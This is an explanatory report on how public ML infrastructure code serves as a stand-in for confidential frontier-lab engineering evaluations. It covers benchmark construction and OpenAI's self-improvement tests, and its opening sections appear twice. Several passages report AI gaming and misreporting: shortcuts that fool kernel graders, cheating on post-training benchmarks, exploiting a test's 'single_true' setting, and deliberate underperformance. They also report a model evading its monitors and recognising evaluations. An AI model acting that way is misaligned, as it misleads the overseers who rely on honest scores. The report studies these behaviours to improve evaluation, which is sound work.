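# Open-source machine-learning infrastructure as a public stand-in for confidential AI lab engineering

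## What does it mean for public code to stand in for confidential lab work?

Open-source machine-learning infrastructure is publicly available software for training and running neural networks. Companies, universities and volunteers develop it in the open, so anyone can read the code and its change history. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI do similar engineering on confidential code. They also test their models on that confidential work and publish the scores without the tasks. Researchers elsewhere therefore build broadly similar tasks from public repositories, which are meant to represent the lab work that outsiders cannot see.

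### The software between a chip and a chatbot

The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU or other accelerator. FlashInfer is a public library of kernels, many of them for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the pieces before it.

A training framework trains a neural network across many chips. Megatron-LM, for example, splits the model or the data across GPUs and passes partial results between them. After training, an inference server such as vLLM runs the model for users. It collects their requests, groups those that the chip can process together, and manages the memory each answer needs as the answer gets longer. A model library such as Hugging Face Transformers provides implementations of many models, so engineers don't have to write each one from its published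 description. Most of this software is built on PyTorch, a more general training framework.

The layers depend closely on one another. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, though no change to vLLM explained the crashes. FlashInfer's developers had released a new version in between, and vLLM's build had included it automatically. New releases of Transformers caused the same problem.

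Each of these projects keeps its code in a repository, which stores every past version. Each recorded change is called a commit. To change the shared code, someone opens a pull request, which contains the proposed change and its discussion and review, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. Running these tests automatically on proposed changes is called continuous integration. In June 2026, vLLM's maintainers merged 1,918 commits, about 64 a day. vLLM's test suite has 266 jobs in 37 groups. A documentation change may trigger a handful of these jobs, while a change to important kernels may trigger more than 100.

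A change can pass all these tests and still be bad. Luu gives the example of vLLM 0.20.0, which was released in May 2026 with two faults the tests had missed. One broke a model when users split it across several GPUs of a recent NVIDIA type. The other sharply cut another model's throughput, the number of tokens a server handles per second. The maintainers issued two emergency patches within days. Anyone who uses a project's tests to grade an AI model will also miss some faults like these.

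### How a past change becomes a task

The usual method comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes in Python projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how benchmark builders look for a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. They then give an AI agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code) the issue report and the code from before the fix.

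*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) sketches an example in which a component that loads datasets crashes when a dataset has no metadata. A later pull request adds a null check, a line or two of code that checks whether the metadata exists before reading it. Suppose the pull request also added a test that loads a dataset without metadata.

1. The builders take a snapshot of the repository just before the merge, with the crash still in it. The change that human engineers actually merged becomes the reference patch.
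2. They split the pull request into a fix and a test, the division that *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses for projects in the Rust language. The null check is the fix. The new test goes to the graders.
3. They check that the task works. With only the new test added to the snapshot, that test must fail; with the null check added as well, it must pass, and every test that passed before must still pass. If no test changes from fail to pass, they drop the task.
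4. They describe the problem without the solution. In the example the whole instruction is "Fix a bug in dataset metadata parsing within the DatasetLoader module", which names neither the faulty function nor the missing check.
5. The agent searches the snapshot, edits files and hands in a patch. In Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Φ-Bench*, the agent works without network access or the repository's Git history, so that it cannot look up the merged fix.
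6. The builders apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the snapshot and run the tests.

The agent's patch does not usually have to resemble the reference patch. An agent might fill in an empty record where the engineers wrote a null check, and its patch would still be accepted if it passed the tests. If the original change made the software faster, the benchmark's builders also time both patches. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes to vLLM and SGLang, another inference server, and gives the agent a description of the bottleneck. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a performance test instead.

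Step 4 and the choice of tests require most of the judgement. For SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, human engineers removed tasks with vague descriptions or needlessly strict tests, as *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) recounts. Tests that are too weak are harder to spot. Suppose an agent stops the crash by skipping every dataset that lacks metadata. If the test checks only that loading no longer crashes, the patch passes and some of the training data is silently lost.

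Weak tests of this sort are common in machine-learning infrastructure. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 tasks built from Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl, a framework for training models by reinforcement learning. In 24 of the tasks, the project's own tests don't check any numerical result of the change. Of the 15 changes meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 came with no test of the saving. One verl change was supposed to send only the model weights that had changed since the last step, but a wrong patch that sent 65,536 entries when only 655 had changed still passed the project's tests. Deng and colleagues used an agent to write wrong patches like this one, and then to write hidden tests that reject them. Six models made 216 submissions. The projects' own tests accepted 102, but only 69 of those also passed the hidden tests, so grading with the projects' tests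 alone, as is usual, would have counted almost 50% more successes.

The original descriptions caused the opposite problem, because they often omit the names of functions that the tests call. When Deng and colleagues used them as prompts for the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, with the hidden tests in place, neither of the two models they tried resolved any. With rewritten prompts, the same models resolved 52.6% and 42.1%, so scores of this kind depend partly on how the task is written.

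Filtering removes most of a repository's history. Deng and colleagues started from 21,389 merged pull requests and kept only changes of at least 1,000 lines that came with new tests, which would have excluded a small fix such as a null check. Experts then chose from the remaining changes by hand. Ding and colleagues narrowed 5,215 candidates to 85 tasks, some of which they made by deleting working code and asking the agent to restore it. The resulting tasks are limited to work that somebody could isolate and check automatically, which is much narrower than what maintainers normally do.

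### Why outsiders want stand-ins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a test on 41 real bugs from the company's internal research experiments. The bugs had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve, and the model scored 78.05%. This is an internal evaluation, meaning a test on the developer's own confidential work that is reported only in summary. Readers cannot look at the bugs, run another model on them, or check whether the grading would have accepted a patch like the one that skips datasets. That last limitation seems to me to matter, given what Deng and colleagues found in public test suites.

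## What does it mean for public code to stand in for confidential lab work?

Open-source machine-learning infrastructure is public software for training and running neural networks. Companies, universities and volunteers develop it in the open, so anyone can read the code and its change history. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI do similar engineering on confidential code. They also test their models on that confidential work and publish the scores without the tasks. Researchers elsewhere therefore use public repositories to build tasks of the same general kind, which are meant to stand in for the lab work that outsiders cannot see.

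### The software between a chip and a chatbot

The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, directly on a GPU or other accelerator. FlashInfer is a public library of kernels, many of them for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the pieces before it.

A training framework such as Megatron-LM trains a neural network across many chips. It splits the model or the data across GPUs and passes partial results between them. An inference server such as vLLM then runs the trained model for users. It collects their requests, groups those the chip can process together, and manages the memory each answer needs as it grows. A model library such as Hugging Face Transformers provides implementations of many models, so engineers need not write each one from its published description. Most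 of this software is built on PyTorch, a more general training framework.

The layers depend closely on one another. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, though no change to vLLM explained the crash. FlashInfer's developers had released a new version in between, and vLLM's build had included it automatically. New Transformers releases caused the same problem.

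Each of these projects keeps its code in a repository, which stores every past version. Each recorded change to the code is called a commit. Someone who wants to change the shared code opens a pull request, where people discuss and review the proposed change, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results, and continuous integration means running those tests automatically on proposed changes. In June 2026, vLLM's maintainers merged 1,918 commits, about 64 a day. vLLM's test suite has 266 jobs in 37 groups. A change to the documentation may trigger a handful of jobs, while a change to important kernels may trigger more than 100.

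A change can pass all these tests and still be bad. Luu cites vLLM version 0.20.0, released in May 2026 with two faults that the tests had missed. One broke a model when users split it across several NVIDIA GPUs of a recent type. The other sharply cut a different model's throughput, the number of tokens a server handles per second. The maintainers issued two emergency patches within days. Anyone who uses a project's tests to grade an AI model will miss similar faults.

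### How a past change becomes a task

The usual method comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes in Python projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how the builders look for a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. They then give an AI agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code) the issue report and the code from before the fix.

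*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a component that loads datasets and crashes when a dataset has no metadata. A later pull request adds a null check, a line or two of code that confirms the metadata exists before reading it. Suppose the pull request also adds a test that loads a dataset without metadata.

1. The builders take a snapshot of the repository just before the merge, with the crash still in it. The change that human engineers actually merged becomes the reference patch.
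2. They split the pull request into a fix and a test, the division that *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses for projects in the Rust language. The null check is the fix. The new test goes to the graders.
3. They check that the task works. With only the new test added to the snapshot, that test must fail; with the null check added as well, it must pass, and every test that passed before must still pass. If no test changes from fail to pass, they drop the task.
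4. They describe the problem without the solution. In the example the whole instruction is "Fix a bug in dataset metadata parsing within the DatasetLoader module", which names neither the faulty function nor the missing check.
5. The agent searches the snapshot, edits files and hands in a patch. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Φ-Bench*, cut off the network and withheld the repository's Git history at this stage, so that the agent could not look up the merged fix.
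6. The builders apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the snapshot and run the tests.

The agent's patch usually does not have to resemble the reference patch. An agent might fill in an empty record where the engineers wrote a null check, and the graders would accept it if the tests passed. If the original change made the software faster, the builders also time both patches. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes to the inference servers vLLM and SGLang, and gives the agent a description of the bottleneck. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a performance test instead.

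Wording the problem and choosing the tests require most of the judgement. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) recounts how human engineers created SWE-bench Verified by removing SWE-bench tasks with vague descriptions or needlessly strict tests. Tests that are too weak are harder to spot. For example, an agent might stop the crash by skipping every dataset that lacks metadata. If the test checks only that loading no longer crashes, the patch passes and some of the training data is lost without warning.

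Weak tests of this sort are common in machine-learning infrastructure. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan et al., 2026) contains 36 tasks built from Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl, a framework for training models by reinforcement learning. In 24 of the tasks, the project's own tests check no numerical result of the change. Of the 15 changes meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 had no test of the saving. One verl change, for instance, was supposed to send only the model weights that had changed since the last step, but a wrong patch that sent 65,536 entries when only 655 had changed still passed. Deng and colleagues used an agent to write wrong patches like this one and then to write hidden tests that reject them. Of 216 submissions from six models, 102 passed the official tests, but only 69 of those also passed the hidden tests. Grading with the official tests alone would therefore have credited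 the models with almost 50% more successes.

The original descriptions had the opposite problem, because they leave out the names of functions that the tests call. When Deng and colleagues used them as prompts for the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, with the hidden tests in place, neither of the two models they tried resolved any. With rewritten prompts, the same models resolved 52.6% and 42.1%, so a score of this kind depends partly on how the task is written.

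Filtering for suitable tasks removes most of a repository's history. Deng and colleagues started with 21,389 merged pull requests and kept only changes of at least 1,000 lines that came with new tests, which excludes small fixes such as a null check. Experts then chose from these by hand. Ding and colleagues narrowed 5,215 candidates to 85 tasks, and one of their methods was to delete working code and have the agent write it again. The remaining tasks can be isolated and checked automatically, and they cover a much narrower range of work than maintainers usually do.

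### Why outsiders want stand-ins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a test on 41 real bugs from the company's internal research experiments. The bugs had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve, and the model scored 78.05%. This is an internal evaluation, meaning a test on the developer's own confidential work that is reported only in summary. Readers get the score and a short description, but they cannot inspect the bugs, run another model on them, or check whether the grading would have accepted something like the patch that skips datasets. These limits matter given what Deng and colleagues found in public test suites.

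The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes withhold information to protect trade secrets, but notes that outsiders know little about how developers build and evaluate their most advanced models. By contrast, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that most public benchmarks are open to everyone, so other people can reproduce and check a model's score.

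The alternative to using public code is to give a few outsiders access to confidential work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. In a separate review, METR (2026) used non-public material to examine Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating its own research, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such access lets reviewers examine a lab's work more deeply than any public benchmark can. But it requires the developer's consent, which stand-in tasks do not, and other readers have to take the reviewer's word for whatever stays confidential.

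People try to learn about more than model scores from public code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They cite this as part of their case for audits inside frontier labs. Applying findings from open projects to closed labs needs the same kind of support as inferring internal scores from public ones.

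### Three claims and the evidence for them

Someone who cites a public score as evidence about a lab may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that the public tasks are similar in content to the lab's own. A stronger claim is that models that do better on the public tasks also do better on the internal ones. The strongest is that the public score can replace the internal one, so that a reader who had only the public score would judge the model the same way.

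Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this concept to 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles on these benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Public tasks have similar content to a lab's work if they have what Bean and colleagues call content validity, meaning that they represent all the important aspects of the thing of interest. Establishing this would require an inventory of the lab's engineering work, with rough proportions, to compare with the list of public tasks. Ding and colleagues provide such a public list. They sorted material from 2,260 research papers and 1,852 repositories into 62 topics, and chose their tasks to cover them. For the lab's work, outsiders have only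 descriptions of internal tests and whatever code the developers have released. Even if the public code matched the lab's, the work could still differ. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, object that real research and development has vaguer goals, longer time spans and more coordination between projects than benchmarks capture.

For some purposes, public code only needs to resemble confidential lab work in content. Deng and colleagues found that 48% of the submissions they analysed contained code that did not fit the program around it, and that fewer than 2% of the checks agents wrote for themselves concerned memory, time or traffic. A lab engineer can reasonably watch for the same mistakes without knowing whether scores on public code agree with scores on lab work.

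Testing whether public scores track internal ones requires running the same models on public and internal tasks with comparable agent scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and working loop). Two scores that rise together over the years are weak evidence, since newer models do better at nearly everything. Similar gaps between models of the same age on public and internal tasks would be stronger evidence. Even public benchmarks can disagree about these gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each resolved 30.6% of the tasks in *InfraDev*, but scored 24.5%, 28.1% and 13.3% in *Φ-Bench*, although both benchmarks draw on Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl. Differences in scoring and scaffolds may explain much of the disagreement, and such differences would also exist between any public benchmark and a lab's private one.

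Scores on public code and on confidential lab work can correlate even if the content of the tasks differs, because general programming skill raises both. Similar content matters mainly because it gives reason to expect the correlation to last when models or training methods change.

To replace an internal test with a public one, researchers would have to calibrate it by estimating what internal score a given public score implies, and with what margin of error. They would have to fit that relationship on some models and test it on others, preferably later ones and from more than one developer. They would also have to keep testing it, because Chan and colleagues warn that tasks from public sources can leak into training data, which would raise the public score without changing the internal one. The acceptable margin of error depends on the decision. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05%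 below the company's indicative threshold for "High" capability at AI self-improvement, and on a test of 41 bugs each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points. A public substitute would have to be accurate enough to put a model on the right side of that threshold.

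## What do frontier labs' internal engineering evaluations test?

OpenAI describes in some detail how it tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which capabilities need extra safeguards, has a category called AI self-improvement, with levels that include High and Critical. OpenAI runs five tests in this category. Two use the company's own bugs and hardware. The other three use mostly public models, datasets and competitions, so OpenAI itself relies on public tasks to learn about part of the kind of work it does.

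The suite reflects OpenAI's judgement about which skills matter. Anthropic and Google DeepMind make their own choices, so a public task that matched OpenAI's tests well might not match theirs.

| Test | What the agent works on | Stated limits | Score | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments | None | Apparently the share of bugs solved | Confidential |
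| KernelGen 1P | Kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | None | Correctness, and speed against a baseline | Confidential |
| NanoGPT | Training code for a small language model | One H100 GPU | Share of the baseline's training time saved | Probably public |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Three open base models and four benchmarks | One H100 GPU, five hours | Share of the gap to a finished model closed | Public |
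| MLE-Bench Revised | 72 machine-learning problems | Three trial submissions | Percentile among reference solutions | Public problems, private reference solutions |

### Bugs from OpenAI's own experiments

OpenAI chose debugging because a bug in an experiment wastes compute and delays the answer to a research question. Finding the bug often means searching through a lot of information, but it doesn't require new infrastructure. The company therefore expects gains in debugging to be an early sign of broader gains in research ability.

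Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI does not say how many attempts it ran, so the score could also be an average over several. If the 41 were a random sample of similar bugs, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 88%. But somebody picked these bugs, so the uncertainty about Astra's performance on OpenAI's bugs in general is larger.

The evaluation also includes six alignment-auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour, or a bad training environment, that OpenAI had already found in real experiments. Most public bug-fix tasks are easier in one respect, because the agent starts with a description of the fault, while here the model is not told what to look for. OpenAI does not make clear whether the six are among the 41 tasks. The score of 78.05% suggests that it covers 41 tasks in total, since no whole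 number of successes out of 47 gives that percentage.

The grading is the largest unknown for someone building a public version. OpenAI describes the test as finding and resolving bugs, but its interpretation of Astra's score mentions searching codebases, inspecting experiments and identifying likely causes. Suppose a model learns too slowly because the data loader repeats some examples. One grader might compare the agent's explanation with the researchers' diagnosis. Another might apply the agent's fix and rerun the experiment, which could take many GPUs. An agent that correctly identifies the data loader as the cause but repairs it badly would pass with the first grader and fail with the second.

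The "hours to days" figure is how long OpenAI's researchers took to solve the bugs in the course of their work, not a human score under test conditions. Because researchers eventually solved every bug in the set, the test can't measure how a model would do on bugs that nobody at OpenAI has found.

### Kernels for hardware that outsiders do not have

In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes kernels for what OpenAI calls its first-party hardware. It receives a development environment, reference materials, a program that times kernels, and tests of correctness and speed. The kernel must first give correct results, and the agent then tries to make it run faster than a baseline. OpenAI does not publish the number of kernels or the scoring formula.

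OpenAI lists shortcuts that it treats as invalid. An agent might run the calculation on the host machine's CPU instead of the accelerator, interfere with the benchmark so that a slow kernel appears fast, or fit its kernel to the grading program, for example by handling only the input sizes that the tests use. These shortcuts are also possible in a public kernel benchmark, and outsiders can copy OpenAI's rules against them without access to the hardware.

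The unfamiliarity of OpenAI's hardware is harder to copy in a public task. OpenAI says that success depends on understanding unfamiliar hardware and the limits of its runtime, the software that launches kernels on it. A model that writes a kernel for a common NVIDIA GPU may have seen a lot of similar code in training, including public libraries such as FlashInfer. It has presumably seen far less code for OpenAI's hardware and must rely more on the reference materials. A public task on an NVIDIA GPU could therefore test optimisation well but give little evidence of how a model handles a chip it has barely encountered. Using an accelerator with little public code would partly solve this problem.

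OpenAI reports that Astra performs strongly on KernelGen 1P. Of the less capable models, GPT-6 Sol scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. On the debugging test, both newer models scored slightly lower than the ones they replaced. A public kernel benchmark is more likely to measure something close to KernelGen 1P if it ranks Astra first and GPT-6 Sol below GPT-5.6 Sol than if it only ranks Astra first.

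### Training a small model faster

The NanoGPT test concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. OpenAI gives the agent one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and a working setup for training a small language model. The agent can change the training code and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It aims to produce a script that trains the model to a target validation perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on) in as little time as possible.

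The score is the share of the baseline's training time that the agent saves:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

OpenAI limits the result to between 0 and 1. A script slower than the baseline gets 0, and only a script that trained the model in zero time would get 1. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it takes 27.62% of the baseline's time and is about 3.6 times as fast.

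The formula makes gains near the top look small. If the baseline takes 60 minutes, the best human solution takes about 16.6. Raising the score from there to 80% would require cutting the time to 12 minutes, a reduction of more than a quarter. The same 7.6-point rise from zero would require cutting the baseline by less than 8%, to about 55.4 minutes. Someone comparing this score with a public result should first convert both into training times or speedups.

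NanoGPT is also the name of a public project for training small GPT models, and a public speedrun contest has the same goal of reaching a fixed loss quickly. OpenAI does not identify its baseline script or say where the best human solution came from. Both are probably public, but an outsider can't be sure of starting from the same baseline.

Astra did better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI states that the task does not demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Derisking a run means finding out beforehand, usually with smaller experiments, whether the choices behind it will work at full size. The task also uses only one GPU, so it does not test coordination between many chips. OpenAI applies its caveat to a test it runs itself, so the caveat applies equally to public versions of the task.

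### Turning a base model into a useful one

In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has to turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers post-train it with example answers or reinforcement learning. OpenAI gives the agent a base model, one H100 GPU, internet access, a store of datasets from Hugging Face (a public platform for sharing models and data) and five hours. The agent chooses the data and training method, and decides how to spend the remaining time after each intermediate result.

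OpenAI tests 12 combinations, pairing each of three open base models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B) with each of four public benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short Python programs) and BFCL (calling software functions correctly). The full PostTrainBench suite has more combinations and allows ten hours for each.

The score places the agent's model between two existing ones:

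score = (agent's model − base model) / (instruction-tuned model − base model)

If the base model gets 20% on a benchmark and the instruction-tuned reference model gets 60%, an agent's version that gets 50% has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap and scores 0.75. OpenAI again limits the score to between 0 and 1, so a version that got 70% would score the same as one that got 60%.

An obvious way to cheat is to train on the benchmark's own questions. A language model judge checks for this and similar strategies, and gives a 0 to any attempt it classifies as cheating. An outsider can obtain the base models and benchmarks and apply the formula, but their results could differ from OpenAI's if their judge were stricter or their agent scaffold worse.

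The agent also has a narrower job than the people who made the reference model, because it has to raise only one benchmark score at a time, while they had to make a model that is good at many things. A high score shows that an agent can run a small post-training project from start to finish. It is weaker evidence that the agent could post-train a general assistant, where improving one ability can damage another.

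### Competitions with a private yardstick

OpenAI published the original MLE-Bench in 2024. Its problems are in the style of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants train a model on supplied data and submit its predictions for a hidden test set. For MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems, OpenAI kept the most informative of the old problems and replaced others with problems from 2025 and 2026, including the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge and a 2026 challenge from OpenADMET.

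Agents receive the data, instructions and computing resources, and may make up to three trial submissions. After each one, they see their score on the test set and can improve their solution. This imitates a competition leaderboard. It also lets an agent pick whichever approach happened to do best on the same data used to grade it, though three submissions give it little opportunity to do so.

OpenAI first runs a system that uses extra computation to produce a set of solutions that do well on the hidden test set. It then tests agents without that system and bases their final score on how their solutions rank against this set, not against human competitors' solutions. A solution that beats 30% of the set is at the 30th percentile, even if it would have won the original competition.

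An outsider who collected the same 72 problems and ran the same model still couldn't calculate OpenAI's score, because the reference solutions are private. If OpenAI rebuilt the reference solutions with a stronger model, a solution being graded could fall in rank without having changed. The company acknowledges that the revised test is closer to saturation than the original, meaning top models' scores will soon be too high to tell the models apart, but considers it more informative for now.

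### Why the target keeps moving

In December 2025, OpenAI listed four self-improvement tests in its safety document for GPT-5.2. One, OpenAI PRs, used pull requests that the company's engineers had merged internally. The others were MLE-Bench; PaperBench, in which models try to reproduce published AI research; and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of questions about problems that had delayed the company's work. The current suite, introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, retains only MLE-Bench from those four, in revised form.

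OpenAI wanted longer and more realistic tasks, and it gives two other reasons for the change. Monorepo-Bench, another of the earlier tests, was becoming saturated. (A monorepo is one repository that holds the code of many projects.) OpenAI also reviewed OpenAI-Proof Q&A and found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions.

Unsolvable problems lower the highest score a model can get, and this is hard to notice from outside. If two problems in ten have no solution, a perfect model scores 80% and would never cross a safety threshold of 85%.

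The tasks in OpenAI PRs, one of the retired tests, started from merged pull requests, as most public benchmark tasks do. OpenAI does not describe any of its five current tests as working that way, so most public benchmarks resemble a kind of test that OpenAI appears to have dropped.

Pull requests can still provide difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose launch introduced the new suite, resolved fewer than a third of the tasks in Deng and colleagues' *InfraDev*. Large changes and strict hidden tests can evidently keep such tasks difficult. The more serious mismatch is that a merged pull request starts from a change somebody has already decided to make, whereas the debugging test requires the agent to find out why an experiment went wrong.

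### From five scores to one decision

OpenAI uses these tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it judged that none of its three new models had reached High for AI self-improvement. It made the same judgement about GPT-6 Astra in September. Eleven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did meet the threshold, though GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first externally released model at that level. Mowshowitz had expected this based on its capabilities and gave OpenAI credit for admitting it.

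OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the self-improvement evaluations OpenAI used to assess the High level from additional ones it reports for information. A public benchmark could closely match one of the informational tests and still have little bearing on OpenAI's decision about whether a model reaches High.

The thresholds are harder to interpret for engineering than for biology. For several biology tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at the score of an 80th-percentile expert and describes the experts it tested. It calls the debugging threshold "indicative" but does not explain how it chose that threshold. In an appendix, OpenAI places Astra below the Critical threshold on the debugging test, while in the main text it places Astra below the High threshold. Both can be true, but the High threshold is the one that mattered for the release.

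OpenAI also regards its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different agent scaffold might improve performance. Results also vary with the amount of reasoning. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began to report curves across levels of reasoning effort instead of single scores, and it warned that figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those published earlier. To compare a public score with an internal one, a researcher would have to match the task, the model version and the effort setting.

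A lower bound on a model's ability may also be low because the model deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this in evaluations without being caught. That happened under adversarial conditions and is not evidence that Astra underperformed deliberately on the engineering tests. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Models could also recognise public tests and underperform on them.

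### Who finds the mistakes

Both public and private tests contain errors, but these are found in different ways, as examples from elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra document show. SEC-bench Pro is a public test of whether agents can find security flaws in the engines that run JavaScript. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably determine whether an agent had found the intended flaw. It improved the grading and reported the change to the maintainer, as anyone else could have done.

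A private biology test had a different fault. Models had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a setting in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the models' transcripts, disclosed it, and gave it as one of its reasons for retiring the test. Readers of the debugging and kernel scores rely on OpenAI having checked those tests just as carefully.

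OpenAI also has a much broader source of confidential engineering work than its 41 bugs. Before releasing Astra, it took more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how Astra would handle them. It graded these runs for misaligned behaviour, not for success. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These everyday tasks probably represent engineering at OpenAI better than a hand-picked set of difficult bugs, but the company has not published success rates for them.

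In cybersecurity, OpenAI ran a public test and a private one of the same design. Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench, which requires working attacks on 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine. It succeeded 31.5% of the time on an internal version limited to flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff. The two scores are not fully comparable because the public one combines five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the public result, though the newer flaws may simply be harder. It has published no comparable pair of results for debugging or kernels, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap there would be as large.

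## Which kinds of frontier-lab work have a public counterpart?

OpenAI's five self-improvement tests cover a few jobs that the company considers informative, but people in a frontier lab do many others. Working out how much of a lab's work public code can represent requires a list of that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published such a list in June 2026, and OpenAI has since used it to sort the work its researchers give to agents.

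### A list of the jobs inside a lab

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks with the help of O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that O\*NET is too broad for this purpose. Its first task for computer research scientists, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's researchers therefore wrote a narrower list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories:

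1. **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training and evaluations, and operate the hardware and the servers that answer users.
5. **Analyse** experiments, models, deployment and work from outside the company.
6. **Communicate** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

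Suppose a team wants to try a new filter for web text. The work has six steps, and a code repository would normally cover only the third, writing the code. First, somebody decides that the idea should get some GPUs, and somebody specifies the filter and a fair comparison. An engineer then writes the code. The team trains two small models, one with the filter and one without, works out whether the difference is real, and tells the people preparing the next large model.

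Epoch's researchers drew up the list from published literature and brainstorming, not by watching people work in a lab. They call it a first attempt and ask for corrections. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development, but some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would have appeared under several stages. They made the list partly to avoid "streetlighting", their term for extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Readers can use it to see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score applies to.

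They also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, which is separate from whether outsiders can see or try the task.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the company's coding-agent tokens into Epoch's categories. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August, agent use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

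Token counts are a poor measure of how much a kind of work matters. An agent that writes a data loader produces thousands of tokens, while a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence. The figures also leave out the work people still do themselves, which OpenAI says includes setting research priorities and deciding what to scale. So planning could take up much of the researchers' day even if it accounts for few of the agents' tokens. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort over time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

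The growth in technical help fits a change in how OpenAI's researchers get support. Daily posts fell in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes these changes to agents being good at troubleshooting its infrastructure. Its evidence is mostly the timing and colleagues' reports, but the explanation is plausible.

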